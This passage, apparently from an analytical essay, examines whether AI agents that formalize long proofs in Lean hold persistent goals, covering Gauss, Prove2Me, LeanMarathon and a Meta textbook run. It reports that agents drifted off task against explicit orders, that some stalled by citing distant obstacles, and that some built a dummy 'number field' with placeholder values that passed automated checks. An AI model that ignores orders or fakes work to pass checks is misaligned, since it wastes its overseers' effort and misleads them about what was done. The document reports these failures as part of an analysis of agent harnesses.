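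The 140-line proof was unnecessary because Mathlib already contains the theorem as `irrational_sqrt_two`. If the Conductor had searched the library, it could have replaced the proof with one citation. Every lemma was correct and useful to the proof, so only someone who asked what the whole proof was for would have found that it was unnecessary.

The Solver's job can be hard without requiring any interest in the project. In May 2025, Kontorovich tried AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system trained on competition problems, on a lemma from his own work, that the Riemann zeta function has absolute value at least 1 near the point *s* = 1. AlphaProof found a long proof that even an expert could barely follow. Because some statements are false, the system searches for a proof and a disproof of any given statement at the same time. Either result completes its task, and its target lasts only as long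 as the search.

Kontorovich calls his scheme "quasi-autoformalization" because he is happy for a person to step in, including as a kind of chief Conductor. He writes that in the Gauss project, the mathematician Jared Lichtman of Math, Inc. served as Decomposer, while Gauss translated and solved autonomously.

### The theorem and its error term

To measure how the primes thin out, the project used a function called ψ(*x*), which adds log *p* for every number up to *x* that is a power of a single prime *p*. Up to 10, the numbers 2, 4 and 8 each contribute log 2, 3 and 9 each contribute log 3, and 5 and 7 contribute log 5 and log 7, so ψ(10) is about 7.83. The basic prime number theorem is that ψ(*x*) divided by *x* tends to 1. Stronger versions also limit how far ψ(*x*) can differ from *x*. Kontorovich's 2025 slides, *Workshop on PNT+*, list three versions. In the table, *c* is a positive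 constant, and each bound holds up to a constant factor.

| Version | Size of the error ψ(*x*) − *x* | Finished in Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | a vanishing fraction of *x* | April 2024, by volunteers |
| Medium | at most *x* · exp(−*c* (log *x*)^(1/10)) | July 2025, by volunteers |
| Strong | at most *x* · exp(−*c* (log *x*)^(1/2)) | September 2025, by Math, Inc. with Gauss |

The last two exponents give very different bounds. If *x* = e^1024, a number with 445 digits, and *c* were 1 in both bounds, the medium bound would allow an error of about 14% of *x*, since the tenth root of 1024 is 2 and e⁻² is about 0.14. The strong bound would allow an error of about one part in 80 trillion, since the square root of 1024 is 32.

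Both exponents come from known facts about the zeros of the zeta function. The proof expresses ψ(*x*) as an integral along a vertical line in the complex plane, and moving the line to the left makes the error smaller. But the line can move only through a region without zeros, because the function being integrated becomes infinite at each zero. In the medium proof, the region up to height *T* is about *A*/(log *T*)⁹ wide, where *A* is a constant. Moving the line that far leaves an error of about *x* · exp(−*A* log *x*/(log *T*)⁹), and cutting the line off at height *T* adds an error of about *x*/*T*. The two errors balance when (log *T*)¹⁰ is proportional to log *x*, which gives the exponent 1/10. The classical zero-free region is wider, about *A*/log *T*, and the same balancing gives 1/2.

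### A theorem as a step toward something else

Kontorovich and the mathematician Terence Tao launched their project in January 2024. According to Ecosyste.ms' *primenumbertheoremand*, a copy of the repository's public records, the project's goal was the strong version of the prime number theorem, with the classical error term. Thirty people had contributed code when the copy was made.

The organisers were working towards a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to Kontorovich's slides, that proof would need the Chebotarev density theorem, which generalizes older results about the distribution of primes. Mathlib lacked even the prime number theorem at the time, so they started there.

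That larger aim shaped what they did next. In a March 2024 message to the volunteers, *Outstanding Tasks, V5*, Kontorovich outlined a way to prove the medium version without further complex analysis. He called that version's error term good enough for just about any application. The volunteers finished the weak version in April. Three weeks later, in *Update*, Kontorovich (2024) told them that the strong version now seemed "too much of a detour from our larger goal (Chebotarev)". It required a delicate approximation built from nearby zeros, and he did not know the right way to set that up formally.

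A planner who gives up a stated target because it serves a further goal badly is clearly goal-directed. Math, Inc.'s account of Gauss does not describe the agent making such a decision. The agent had no occasion to, because the company had already chosen the strong theorem as the target.

The strong version stayed on the list. In February 2025, Shuhao Song, who had already formalized it with Bowen Yao in another proof assistant, Isabelle, offered to help. Kontorovich asked him for the Borel–Carathéodory theorem, which bounds a complex function inside a disc in terms of its real part on a larger disc, and called it a "rate-limiting step" toward the classical error term. The volunteers meanwhile worked on the medium version. A July 2025 thread in *PrimeNumberTheorem+*, the Lean community's archive of the project's discussions, is titled "MediumPNT is Done!"

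### Three weeks with Gauss

Math, Inc. opened a public discussion of its proof on 11 September 2025. Math, Inc.'s *The strong Prime Number Theorem*, the description accompanying the code, reports that the proof took three weeks to complete and has over 25,000 lines of Lean, with about 1,100 theorems and definitions. A week later, in the abstract for their MIT talk *Gauss*, Lichtman and Han (2025) presented the proof as completing the challenge that Kontorovich and Tao had set.

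The company also described Gauss as able to work "autonomously for hours". Three weeks is about 500 hours, so even a ten-hour stretch would be about a fiftieth of the project. The aim carried over from one stretch to the next through the blueprint and the people who kept revising it. Nobody in the Lean discussion established how long the stretches were or how many ran side by side. One listener found the MIT talk interesting but "very light on technical details".

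The files show more clearly which work the agent did. Gauss produced four of them, covering complex analysis, the logarithmic derivative, the zeta function and the region where it has no zeros. Three others, including the file for the strong theorem itself, came from the volunteers' project. Poiroux explained in *Math, Inc, and Gauss discussion* (2025) that the company changed a few statements in these three files, mainly to insert the new exponent, and used Gauss to repair the proofs.

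People had therefore done part of the work at the root of the proof graph before Gauss started. Volunteers had already written out how a zero-free region leads to a statement about primes for the medium version. This supports the view that people supplied the plan, and anyone can check it by comparing the files, without relying on the company's description of its agent.

### What happened when a step was too big

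People at Math, Inc. also wrote the blueprint for the new parts. Alper (2025), in the university course slides *Mathematics and AI*, describes it as "very detailed", with about 5,000 lines of LaTeX for 20,000 lines of Lean. Theorems and definitions in the finished code average about 23 lines, a sixth of the length of Kontorovich's proof about √2. Some proofs are very long, but the blueprint divided the work so finely that Adam Topaz, another participant in the Lean discussion, disputed the company's phrase "high-level blueprint". He thought most of the lemmas would be implicit steps in an ordinary written proof.

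Topaz asked what human supervision had meant in practice. Poiroux answered that people refined the statements and proofs in the blueprint when the agent struggled. After a failed attempt, Gauss analyzed the cause. Sometimes it had mistranslated the statement into Lean, sometimes the step was too big, and sometimes the statement in the blueprint was incorrect.

Poiroux's example was a lemma called `I_is_antiderivative`. The name suggests it proves that a function defined by an integral is an antiderivative of another function, meaning that its derivative is that other function. A textbook might cover this in a few lines, but in the project's proof graph the lemma has a network of smaller statements beneath it. Poiroux wrote that the mathematician's role was "critical" in adding such intermediate statements.

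Replanning after an obstacle is one of the marks of a persistent goal, and Gauss did only part of it here. Gauss found and described the obstacle, which takes some understanding of what the lemma required, but a person then decided what to do. In Kontorovich's terms, Gauss was the Conductor only part of the time, and the Decomposer was human throughout.

People also checked the most important Lean statements by hand and rewrote the informal versions when the translation had gone wrong. Jason Rute, another participant, explained the danger with a toy example:

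```lean
theorem half_less_than_one : 1/2 < 1 := by norm_num
```

Lean accepts a proof that 1/2 is less than 1, but unless told otherwise, it treats these numbers as whole numbers and rounds 1/2 down to 0. The theorem then establishes only that 0 is less than 1, so a later proof about fractions can't use it. Poiroux confirmed that errors like this had happened a few times. In later steps, the agent sometimes skipped the faulty lemmas and sometimes used them. Skipping a useless lemma is some evidence that the agent was directing its own work toward the theorem. An agent that uses one has probably accepted the existing lemmas without checking whether they help prove the theorem. Many of the faulty statements were also impossible to prove, and then people had to intervene.

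The order of the work is also consistent with this view. Rute asked whether Gauss had started from the leaves of the graph or from the final goal, and Poiroux replied that it was a mix, "but mainly from the leaf nodes". An agent that starts from the final theorem has to keep working out what the proof still lacks, whereas one that starts from the leaves proves facts that are used many steps later and can rely on the blueprint's author to know that they will be needed.

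### Who wrote the informal proofs

Poiroux's answers about authorship did not quite agree. When Thomas Zhu asked whether a language model had generated the blueprint, Poiroux said that people wrote it but a model had generated some of the informal proofs. Fifty minutes later, he told Daniel Litt that people wrote the TeX files, with no exception. Both answers could be true if people edited a model's drafts and put them into the files themselves, but Poiroux did not say so.

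The discrepancy is small but relevant. An informal proof is a list of steps, so a model that wrote some of these proofs also did some of the splitting into steps. But it would have split up only the proofs of statements that people had already chosen, so the upper part of the plan would still be theirs.

When human teams plan a large formalization, they usually invent new structures as well as splitting up the problem. These structures are definitions that bundle related objects so that later proofs can treat them as one thing. Filippo Nuccio searched the code for Lean's keywords for such definitions and found none. Rute counted about 30 definitions, all of them basic. Matthew Ballard expected human experts to keep decomposing problems and inventing structures, while filling them in would get faster.

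Alfredo Moreira-Rosa, a software engineer, disagreed that this showed a limit of the AI. He wrote that in his field, models produce flat code by default but proper abstractions when someone requests them in an instruction file. He may well be right about what the models can do, but in his example that person still decides that the project needs abstractions.

### Eighteen months against three weeks

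Gauss did in three weeks what volunteers had failed to finish in a year and a half. Rute objected to this comparison within days of the announcement. He pointed out that the volunteers' project had a large learning component and that its participants weren't Lean experts. He added that experts who had formalized the prime number theorem before, in other proof assistants, had probably worked faster and could certainly do it much faster now.

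The project's own messages support him. In July 2025, Kontorovich replied to *Things to work on* (Irving, 2025), a question from a volunteer looking for tasks. He explained that the organisers had been coordinating the summer's work away from the main thread so that newcomers from the Simons workshop could work "without getting scooped by the pro's". He also proposed that everyone pause after the medium version to tidy the code and break it into small pieces for Mathlib. An organiser who only wanted to reach the strong theorem as soon as possible would not have held experts back so that beginners could finish a lemma, or proposed that pause.

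Song and Yao are a closer comparison because they formalized the strong version itself. According to Kontorovich's slides, their work took one month and built on a much larger library of complex analysis than Lean had. By comparison, Gauss's time of three weeks is impressive but not astonishing. Gauss had a smaller library to build on, which makes its result harder to match, but it also had the volunteers' code.

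The volunteers were closer to the strong theorem than the eighteen months suggest. The day after the announcement, Kontorovich (2025) welcomed the result in *Merging with Morph* and wrote that, as far as he could tell, his project lacked only the Borel–Carathéodory theorem. He guessed that adding it would take about 1,000 of Gauss's 22,000 lines. He also apologised to Song, who had claimed the task of proving that theorem, because Gauss had finished it first.

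The comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether Gauss had goals, and mostly shows that two groups of people wanted different things. The volunteers wanted to learn Lean, enlarge Mathlib and eventually reach Chebotarev's theorem, and they accepted delays for the sake of each. Math, Inc. wanted a finished proof, and everything Gauss did served that goal because the company had already set the others aside.

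### Larger gaps near the top

The main difficulty for this view is that the division of labour changed during the three weeks. Poiroux told Rute that Gauss's performance improved as the formalization went on, and that the gaps between blueprint statements were larger closer to the final theorem. Larger gaps leave more of the planning to the agent, which has to find intermediate statements that a person would otherwise have supplied.

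It is hard to draw a simple line between planning and filling in, because even a 23-line proof usually contains intermediate claims that the agent chose, so Gauss was always doing some of the decomposition. People broke the work down only to steps that Gauss could manage, and the size of those steps was growing. Kontorovich had used Claude as the Decomposer for √2, and he wrote that the human share in the Gauss project "may itself become fully automated in future iterations". According to Poiroux's later account in Scientific American, when Gauss formalized sphere packing in dimension 24, the team gave it only the paper.

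However, the evidence from the three weeks is not decisive. The company had adapted the volunteers' files at the top of the graph, so a wide gap there may have been easier to cross than one lower down. By then the agent could also draw on hundreds of lemmas it had already proved, and the people had learned how to write statements it could handle. Poiroux did not separate these causes, and there is no record of the same agent attempting early and late lemmas of equal difficulty.

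Taking larger steps is also not the same as having a lasting goal. An agent that can complete a step worth a day's work has to hold its target for a day, which is longer than an hour but well short of three weeks. Evidence of persistence across the whole project would come from choices between steps, such as leaving one lemma because another mattered more to the theorem. The public discussion contains no example of Gauss doing this. It does show that the amount of planning within each step was rising, and if that continued, a single step would eventually be the size of a project.

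### Doubts about Fermat

On 14 September 2025, three days after the announcement, Rute asked Buzzard whether he would be happy or sad if Math, Inc. beat him to Fermat's Last Theorem. Buzzard said he would be elated, but that he was very unsure how well such systems would handle definitions. Fermat's Last Theorem needs a great many new definitions, while the prime number theorem had needed few. Rute's own guess was "I don't think this approach would currently scale to FLT," and he joked that, for one thing, Lichtman would have to learn the proof.

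The joke contains a serious prediction. If a person has to split up the proof, the agents can get no further than that person's understanding, and very few people understand all of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Eleven months later, Claude agents finished it without anyone at Anthropic writing that kind of blueprint, so the prediction was wrong about agents in general, though it may have been right about Gauss at the time. The agents still had a human plan to follow, since the milestones in Anthropic's published graph closely follow Wiles's proof.

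## The view that the proof graph and the checker produced the coherence

People who favour the third reading of the long proof projects think a project stays coherent if it has a shared record of which statements still need proofs and a checker that rejects bad work. In their view, thousands of agents can each do one small job and stop, and their results will add up to the theorem even if none of them had the theorem in mind. They are therefore not surprised that the Fermat agents finished their proof, although nobody at Anthropic wrote them a blueprint and the proof was far too long for any agent's context window.

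*Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026) describes a typical arrangement, used in a project on a 2020 result in quantum complexity theory. In that project, "the target theorem and its dependency graph define the proof tasks" across sessions, whichever agents are running.

### Six statements and a dispatcher

A toy project shows how this can work. If neither 2 nor 3 divides a whole number *n*, then 24 divides *n*² − 1. For example, when *n* = 7, *n*² − 1 is 48. One proof uses five smaller statements.

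| Label | Statement | Rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Root | If neither 2 nor 3 divides *n*, then 24 divides *n*² − 1 | A and B |
| A | If *n* is odd, then 8 divides *n*² − 1 | C and D |
| B | If 3 does not divide *n*, then 3 divides *n*² − 1 | D and E |
| C | If *n* is odd, then 8 divides (*n* − 1)(*n* + 1) | – |
| D | *n*² − 1 = (*n* − 1)(*n* + 1) | – |
| E | If 3 does not divide *n*, then 3 divides (*n* − 1)(*n* + 1) | – |

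Suppose a short program, the dispatcher, runs the project. It repeatedly finds every unproved statement whose supporting statements all have proofs, gives each one to a fresh worker, and keeps the proofs Lean accepts. Each worker receives only its own statement and the statements that directly support it.

In the first round, the dispatcher hands out C, D and E. The worker on C uses the fact that *n* − 1 and *n* + 1 are neighbouring even numbers, so one of them is a multiple of 4 and their product is a multiple of 8. The worker on D multiplies out a bracket. The worker on E uses the fact that one of *n* − 1, *n* and *n* + 1 must be a multiple of 3, and it isn't *n*. All three then stop. In the next round, two new workers prove A and B by substituting D into C and E. In the last round, a sixth worker proves the root: 8 and 3 have no common factor, so any number they both divide is a multiple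 of 24.

Five of the six workers never saw the number 24. The dispatcher only had to look up which statements had proofs, which takes no mathematics. If the worker on C had failed, the dispatcher would have given C to another worker, and work on A and the root would have waited while work on B went ahead.

The sixth worker could also have gone first:

```lean
theorem partA (n : ℤ) (h : ¬ 2 ∣ n) : 8 ∣ n * n - 1 := by
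  sorry

theorem partB (n : ℤ) (h : ¬ 3 ∣ n) : 3 ∣ n * n - 1 := by
  sorry

theorem root (n : ℤ) (h2 : ¬ 2 ∣ n) (h3 : ¬ 3 ∣ n) :
    24 ∣ n * n - 1 := by
  have a := partA n h2
  have b := partB n h3
  omega
```

The command `omega` runs Lean's procedure for simple whole-number arithmetic. The root now has a proof that depends on two placeholders, and whoever fills them in doesn't need to look at the last theorem.

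### The price of an error

The checker matters at least as much as the graph. Suppose a project has 250 lemmas, about as many as LeanMarathon proved, and workers have a 1% chance of making a mistake on each attempt. If nothing catches the mistakes, the chance that all 250 lemmas are right is 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 8%. If Lean catches every mistake and the dispatcher reassigns the lemma, the workers prove all 250 correctly in an average of about 253 attempts (250/0.99).

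Real workers fail much more often than 1% of the time. In one LeanMarathon run, only 44 of 58 produced work that passed every check. At that rate, 250 lemmas would take about 330 attempts, and the failed attempts would cost money but not damage the project. With no checker, the chance of getting all 250 right would be about one in 10³⁰. If workers made mistakes 1% of the time and a checker caught nine in ten of them, all 250 would be right about 78% of the time.

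This also limits what a persistent goal could contribute. An agent with such a goal still makes mistakes, and if each of the 29,511 theorems in the Fermat proof had a 1% chance of containing an uncaught mistake, the chance of a correct result would be less than 1 in 10¹²⁸.

The sum assumes that failures are due to chance, so another attempt may succeed. But every attempt to prove a false statement fails. If someone had written D as *n*² − 1 = (*n* − 1)², the dispatcher would have kept launching attempts forever, with A, B and the root all blocked. A large project therefore needs a way to replace a bad statement without breaking the work that depends on it.

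### Fixed statements on Prove2Me

Chen and colleagues argue that the obvious way to share a proof among agents, giving them one set of files full of `sorry` placeholders, stops working well as projects grow. They say a change to one lemma forces Lean to recompile everything that depends on it, and agents who edit the same files interfere with one another.

Prove2Me keeps statements separate from their proofs. An agent posts a statement that ends in `sorry`, along with a description in ordinary language, and nobody can edit the statement afterward. To prove it, an agent submits a file containing a theorem named `solution` that matches the statement exactly. The platform compiles the file and accepts it only if it has no `sorry` and no new axioms. An agent can also disprove the statement by submitting a proof of its negation.

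Chen and colleagues call a proof that imports unproved statements, like the one for Huang's theorem, a proof-sketch. The Lean code for the toy root is a small example. Once the platform accepts that sketch, nobody has to show again that the root holds if A and B do.

The rule against editing makes it safe for an author to leave. Suppose the author of the root's proof had gone, and someone then repaired A by adding the condition that *n* is greater than 100. The old proof used A for every odd *n*, so it would no longer work, and its author would not be there to fix it. On Prove2Me, the repairer has to post a new statement and sketch beside the old ones.

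Agents working independently can still duplicate work or misread the source, so each project, or mission, has an ordered list of milestones. A milestone pairs a sentence from the source with one approved Lean version. The person who proposes the mission must confirm each milestone individually, and a moderator reviews them before agents start. Agents prove the approved versions instead of writing their own. They can search the rest of the platform for lemmas to reuse, and a contributor earns credit whenever someone else's proof imports a statement it posted. An agent interested only in credit would therefore have a reason to write lemmas that help prove the shared theorem.

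DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group behind Prove2Me, says the platform made the Fermat proof possible. The group has an interest in saying so, but Anthropic's experience also supports the claim, since the agents failed without Prove2Me and succeeded with it. Anthropic specifically credits the graph with "mitigating memory degradation." The comparison doesn't isolate the platform's effect, though, because about 7% of the non-boilerplate lines in the final proof came from the failed attempts.

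The platform's smaller missions are weaker evidence for the third view. Three agents formalized a theorem in complexity theory in eight days, producing 55,000 lines of Lean, and nine agents spent 16 days on a paper about recovering a matrix from a few of its entries. With so few agents working for so many days, each may have seen a large part of the project. They also posted findings and lessons in a discussion channel, so they knew more than the workers in the toy. Chen and colleagues say that the effects of newer models and the better harness are confounded in all their results, and that separating them would require holding the model fixed and changing only the harness, which they have not yet done.

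### Agents that repair the graph

LeanMarathon comes closer to the toy, because its software limits what each agent can read and change. Zhang and colleagues give an agent called the Blueprinter the published paper and the exact theorems they want. The Blueprinter writes the whole skeleton in Lean, with a placeholder for every proof and a list of the lemmas each proof should use. It is told to keep the "repair radius" small, meaning that if one statement turns out to be wrong, few others should have to change.

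Before any proving starts, an agent called the Target-Reviewer, which cannot edit the file, compares three versions of each target theorem: the one people supplied, the one in the blueprint's prose, and the one in Lean. If they differ, it files a report, an agent called the Refiner makes repairs, and the review starts again. Zhang and colleagues put this stage first because a mistake in a target wastes the work on every proof that supports it.

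Proving then goes in rounds, from the leaves upward. The software gives each statement whose dependencies all have proofs to a separate Worker. The Worker first compares the Lean with the prose, checks that the statement provides what the results that depend on it need, and looks for an easy counterexample. It then tries to write a proof. It can add helper lemmas in a small region of the file just before the statement, but the editing tool rejects any change to the statement. A Worker that finds a defect files a report and stops.

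At the end of a round, the Refiner reviews the reports and may change any part of the graph. If a change breaks a finished proof, the Refiner must replace the whole proof with a placeholder. Lean determines which proofs are broken, so no agent can argue for keeping one.

Every change must pass seven automatic checks before it enters the main file. Some are routine, such as whether the file compiles and whether names are unique. Another compares the dependencies mentioned in the prose with the ones Lean finds. To guard against drift, Zhang and colleagues also added a check that every lemma is used in some later result, which requires no judgement about the mathematics.

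This check ensures that every lemma in the finished file leads toward a target, whatever the agents were aiming at, so one sign of a persistent goal no longer counts as evidence.

The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and shared no memory except the file and the list of reports and proposed changes. Zhang and colleagues tested them on two papers about problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The longest chain in the table is the amount of agent work that had to be done in sequence.

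| Run | Target theorems | Rounds | Workers | Refiners | Lines of Lean | Longest chain of agent work | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős–Graham problem | 4 | 19 | 58 | 7 | 8,513 | 11 h 38 min | $257 |
| Problem 1196 | 1 | 17 | 33 | 6 | 3,988 | 11 h 33 min | $189 |
| Problems 164 and 1217 | 2 | 40 | 111 | 25 | 14,592 | 40 h 43 min | $624 |

The three runs are a strong example of short-lived workers finishing something large. In the Erdős–Graham run, the agents were active for about 21.5 hours in total, or roughly 20 minutes each. Across all three runs, 135 contributions from Workers entered the main file without a conflict, as many as 16 of them from a single round.

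The last run started from the finished file for Problem 1196. Zhang and colleagues added two theorems to the list of targets and restarted the software, which reused all 59 old statements and added 145 new ones. Editing a text file was enough to give the system a new goal. If the goal had been in the agents, changing it would presumably have meant changing the agents or what they remembered.

### Thirty thousand agents without a graph

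*Automatic Textbook Formalization* (Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that used a checker but had no working proof graph. A team mostly at Meta formalized a graduate textbook on algebraic combinatorics of more than 500 pages. They chose 340 of its definitions and theorems as targets and had about 30,000 agents, all running Claude Opus 4.5, work on one shared collection of files. In a week, the agents produced about 130,000 lines of Lean and 5,900 definitions, lemmas and theorems, with every target proved.

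Most of the agents had narrow jobs. The 85 sketchers turned chapters into Lean statements, about 8,700 provers filled in proofs, and 6,500 maintainers worked through a list of reported problems. Nearly half the agents were reviewers, who judged either the mathematics or the code quality. An agent wrote about 19,000 tokens on average, so none of them can have handled much of the book.

Gloeckle and colleagues estimate that the tokens cost about $100,000, or $200 a page, and compare that with the salaries of a team of human experts. They had to estimate because the logs did not record how often the system reused stored input, which is much cheaper than processing it again. Without any reuse, the tokens would have cost $430,000.

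All finished work had to pass through a single queue before it joined the main files. Other agents changed those files while a contribution waited, so it often no longer fitted and went back for repairs. Some agents gave up and reported the difficulty as a new problem. The system launched more maintainers to deal with the reports, and they added more work to the queue. Prove2Me and LeanMarathon avoid this feedback loop because nobody edits a shared file on Prove2Me, and LeanMarathon's Workers each have a separate region.

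The lack of a graph also wasted many agent runs. Agents evidently understood which tasks depended on which, and often noted this in unprompted comments, but the harness did not use the notes and relaunched agents on tasks that could not yet succeed. In total, 4,668 agents stopped because something else was blocking them, more than the 3,490 whose work entered the main files. Gloeckle and colleagues think a dependency graph that set the order of work would have helped.

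Agents also spent effort on results the project did not need. The textbook mentions Kasteleyn's formula, which counts the ways to cover a board with dominoes, but does not prove it. The agents started to build the theory behind the formula despite explicit orders to leave such results alone, partly because the system sent provers to work on any unproved statement in the files that nobody had marked as cited. The toy dispatcher would do the same if someone added the true but irrelevant statement that 5 divides *n*⁴ − 1 whenever 5 does not divide *n*. LeanMarathon's rule about unused lemmas would keep that statement out.

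The harness included 331 agents assigned to track the targets and prevent this kind of derailment, but with only a general instruction to look for problems, they did not investigate deeply enough. When agents had to document their obstacles more strictly, some became what Gloeckle and colleagues call "LLM bureaucrats", who explained at length why a distant problem prevented them from working. A few times, people stopped the run and had agents write a thorough report on the whole project, including the obstacles to each remaining target. A larger share of the work succeeded after that.

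So the checker alone was not enough in this case. It kept the files correct, but the agents still duplicated work, waited for one another and drifted off task until someone reviewed the project as a whole.

### Errors that pass the checker

A statement can be empty even if Lean accepts its proof. For example, Lean's library defines the sum of an infinite series to be 0 if the series doesn't converge to a value. A theorem that such a sum is at most 1 is then true of every series that grows without limit. LeanMarathon's first version of Problem 1196 had this flaw, and after an agent reported it, a condition was added that the series converge. In another run, an agent's condition on a random process was so weak that even a process that never moves would satisfy it.

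Definitions can be wrong too. The textbook uses the Bender–Knuth involutions, rules that rewrite a table of numbers by exchanging some entries *k* and *k* + 1. The agents defined them twice, with a different mistake each time. Provers kept proving lemmas that were true of the faulty versions. When a lemma was false for a faulty version, they left comments and counterexamples. Each prover did its own job properly, but none traced the problem back to the definition.

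The worst case came from LeanMarathon's attempt on a recent OpenAI result about how many pairs of points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The proof uses number fields, which are number systems that extend the fractions, and Lean's library lacked most of the theory it needed. The agents made up a dummy object, called it a number field and filled in the key step with placeholder values. This passed all seven checks. Later steps needed an actual number field, and the run was stuck there for round after round without reaching its target.

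That failure also shows why such errors rarely reach the final theorem. A false lemma never gets a proof, and a true lemma that doesn't mean what its author intended either helps the proofs above it or is useless to them. Only the root statement and the definitions it uses have to be right, so Prove2Me asks people to audit only a mission's core. Bugs in Lean itself are a separate risk, and the developers have since patched the one that Trail of Bits found.

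This mostly supports the third view. The middle of a proof can be full of misunderstandings and the project will still end in a correct theorem, provided that somebody stated the top-level theorem correctly. An agent that clearly understood the purpose of the whole project would make fewer of these mistakes, but the project can succeed without one if it can absorb the wasted work.

### Who builds the graph

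The toy dispatcher's task was easy because the table already existed. Somebody had noticed that 24 is 8 times 3 and that D would serve both halves. Someone else might have tried 4 and 6, which both divide *n*² − 1 for the numbers in question. But 4 and 6 also divide 12, which is not a multiple of 24, so the root would not follow.

A checker such as Lean can catch that mistake and would reject 4 and 6. *Turing Agent* (2026) describes a system in which agents split up a theorem themselves, and the system accepts a split only after Lean verifies that the smaller statements imply the larger one. The same rule applies to each smaller statement.

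However, Lean would accept a split whose only piece is the false claim "24 divides every whole number", because the root theorem follows from it, even though no worker could prove that piece. Lean would also accept a split into pieces harder than the original theorem. The pieces of a good split must imply the theorem and be ones the workers can prove, but the checker can confirm only the implication. To judge the rest, a planner has to think about the theorem and about what the workers can prove, which is close to what people usually mean by keeping a goal in mind.

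In LeanMarathon, agents did that planning throughout the runs. The paper's proof for Problem 1217 is about 62 lines long and has no intermediate lemmas. The agents turned it into roughly 84 statements, expanding what the paper calls "a routine calculation" into about 14 lemmas and a passage beginning "an induction gives" into 22 statements.

In the run on Problem 1196, for example, a Worker got stuck on an estimate for the zeta function. A Refiner reduced it to the claim that a related function, eta, never decreases. Proving that claim required a fact, missing from Lean's library, about a family of probability distributions. Over five successive rounds, Refiners inserted deeper lemmas until they reached statements that Workers could prove. Workers then proved the lemmas from the bottom up, finishing seven rounds after the first Worker reported being stuck.

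Each step was worked out backward from what the proof needed, and the third view was supposed to make that kind of reasoning unnecessary. But the reasoning did not require a planner that persisted across rounds. Each of these rounds had one Refiner, whose information about earlier Refiners' work came only from the file, the reports and the published paper. On Problem 1217, successive Refiners combined several facts into one large statement, and in round 25 another Refiner separated them again to match the paper's order, which broke four finished proofs. A single planner with a memory of the earlier rounds might have avoided the detour, or might have changed the plan just as often.

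The Fermat agents also built their own graph. They wrote every statement except the final theorem, which they connected to the top of the tree some hours into the run. On Day 7, the count of proved theorems beneath it fell. Anthropic explains that no work was lost and that the tree had been rewired, so some proved theorems were no longer on the route to the final theorem. On Day 5, an agent trying to show that a certain operator was compact, a technical property, realized that the statement it was working on did not need this, because an older argument gave the result directly. Workers in the toy take the list of supporting statements as given and never question it.

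Agents had therefore taken over the planning from people, and they did it in many short steps rather than one long plan. The claim that no agent kept the final goal in mind is false for both projects. The weaker claim that no agent had to do so for long fits LeanMarathon well, because its Refiners were short-lived. It may fit the Fermat run too, but Anthropic does not say how long individual agents worked or how much they carried over between sessions.

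### A plan already in print

Defenders of the third view can reply that the agents planned mostly by copying a plan that mathematicians had published. In his post on Xena, Kevin Buzzard identifies the source for the Fermat proof as a 1995 account of Wiles's argument by Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor. The opening steps follow the blueprint of Buzzard's project, and agents adapted 106 files from that project and an earlier one. The Meta team chose a textbook with complete proofs, and every LeanMarathon run began with the paper. Zhang and colleagues also tried a version in which the Refiner could not read the paper, and that version never finished.

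The reply is right about the main route but less convincing about the detail. The account by Darmon, Diamond and Taylor is 154 pages long, and the agents proved about 190 theorems for each page, not counting half a million smaller lemmas. A good part of those theorems must have come from other published work, but an agent still had to find the right source, decide what the proof needed from it and state that precisely.

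Early on Day 6, about five hours after the agents had finished the part of the proof that relies on Mazur, a human reviewer remarked that it did not follow the usual argument. Claude reread the finished statements and agreed. It believed that the agents had used the method of Mazur's 1977 paper, while people normally cite a different one from 1978. An agent had to reconstruct the route from the record afterward, as the third view would lead one to expect. Still, the agents had arrived at a workable method that was not the standard choice, and the published excerpts do not show whether any of them chose it deliberately.

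Published plans can also have gaps. One step in the Erdős–Graham paper relies on a lower bound for one term of a sequence, but the preceding argument guarantees that bound only for the next term. A Worker reported the unjustified step, and a Refiner weakened an earlier lemma to allow for the missing case, after which the proof succeeded. The agents had no correct plan to copy at that point, and the repair took two of them, communicating through a written report.

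## How much human input the larger projects needed

The LeanMarathon agents could repair a gap in a published proof, but people had picked the paper, listed the theorems they wanted and written the software that carried reports from one agent to the next. Every large formalization so far has had human help of this kind. The amount is hard to compare, because developers describe it in phrases such as "largely autonomously" that can cover very different contributions. It helps to split the work into seven items:

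1. choosing the target theorem
2. supplying a source, usually a published proof, for the agents to follow
3. decomposition, or splitting the proof into intermediate statements
4. writing the target as a formal statement in Lean
5. intervening during the run, for instance to set priorities or repair a statement
6. auditing the faithfulness of the formal statements
7. designing the harness

Supplying a published proof makes the agents' work easier, but a person who notices that the agents are proving the wrong theorem is keeping track of the goal for them.

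### Two years of preparation and five days of proving

In eight dimensions, spheres of equal size can fill at most π⁴/384 of space, or about 25%. Maryna Viazovska proved this in 2016, and in March 2024 she and Sidharth Hariharan, then a student, set out to formalize the proof. In *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8*, Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues (2026) describe what their team had done before Math, Inc.'s agent Gauss took over, and what Gauss added. One of the seven authors, Auguste Poiroux, works for Math, Inc.

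The proof uses a theorem that Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies published in 2003. It applies to a smooth, rapidly shrinking function *f* on eight-dimensional space that is not zero everywhere. If *f* is never positive at distance 1 or more from the origin, and its Fourier transform *f̂* is never negative, then no packing can have a density above *f*(0)/*f̂*(0) times the volume of a ball of radius ½. That volume is π⁴/6144 in eight dimensions, so a function with *f*(0)/*f̂*(0) = 16 gives a bound of exactly π⁴/384. Viazovska built such a function from two pieces, *a* and *b*, which she defined as integrals along paths in the complex plane. The Fourier transform leaves *a* unchanged and reverses the sign of *b*.

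Before February 2026, people had written the blueprint, the definitions, the statement of the main theorem and about 20,000 lines of Lean. Some of their choices depended on knowing what Mathlib lacked. On paper, a mathematician can usually move the path of a contour integral freely. Mathlib's version of the theorem that justifies this covered only rectangles, so the team built its paths from horizontal and vertical segments.

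The team also changed the source proof. Viazovska originally checked two inequalities with interval arithmetic, a way of computing with guaranteed error bounds, according to the conference version of Hariharan and colleagues' paper. The team instead used an algebraic proof by one of its members, Seewoo Lee, partly as an opportunity to develop the theory of quasimodular forms in Lean.

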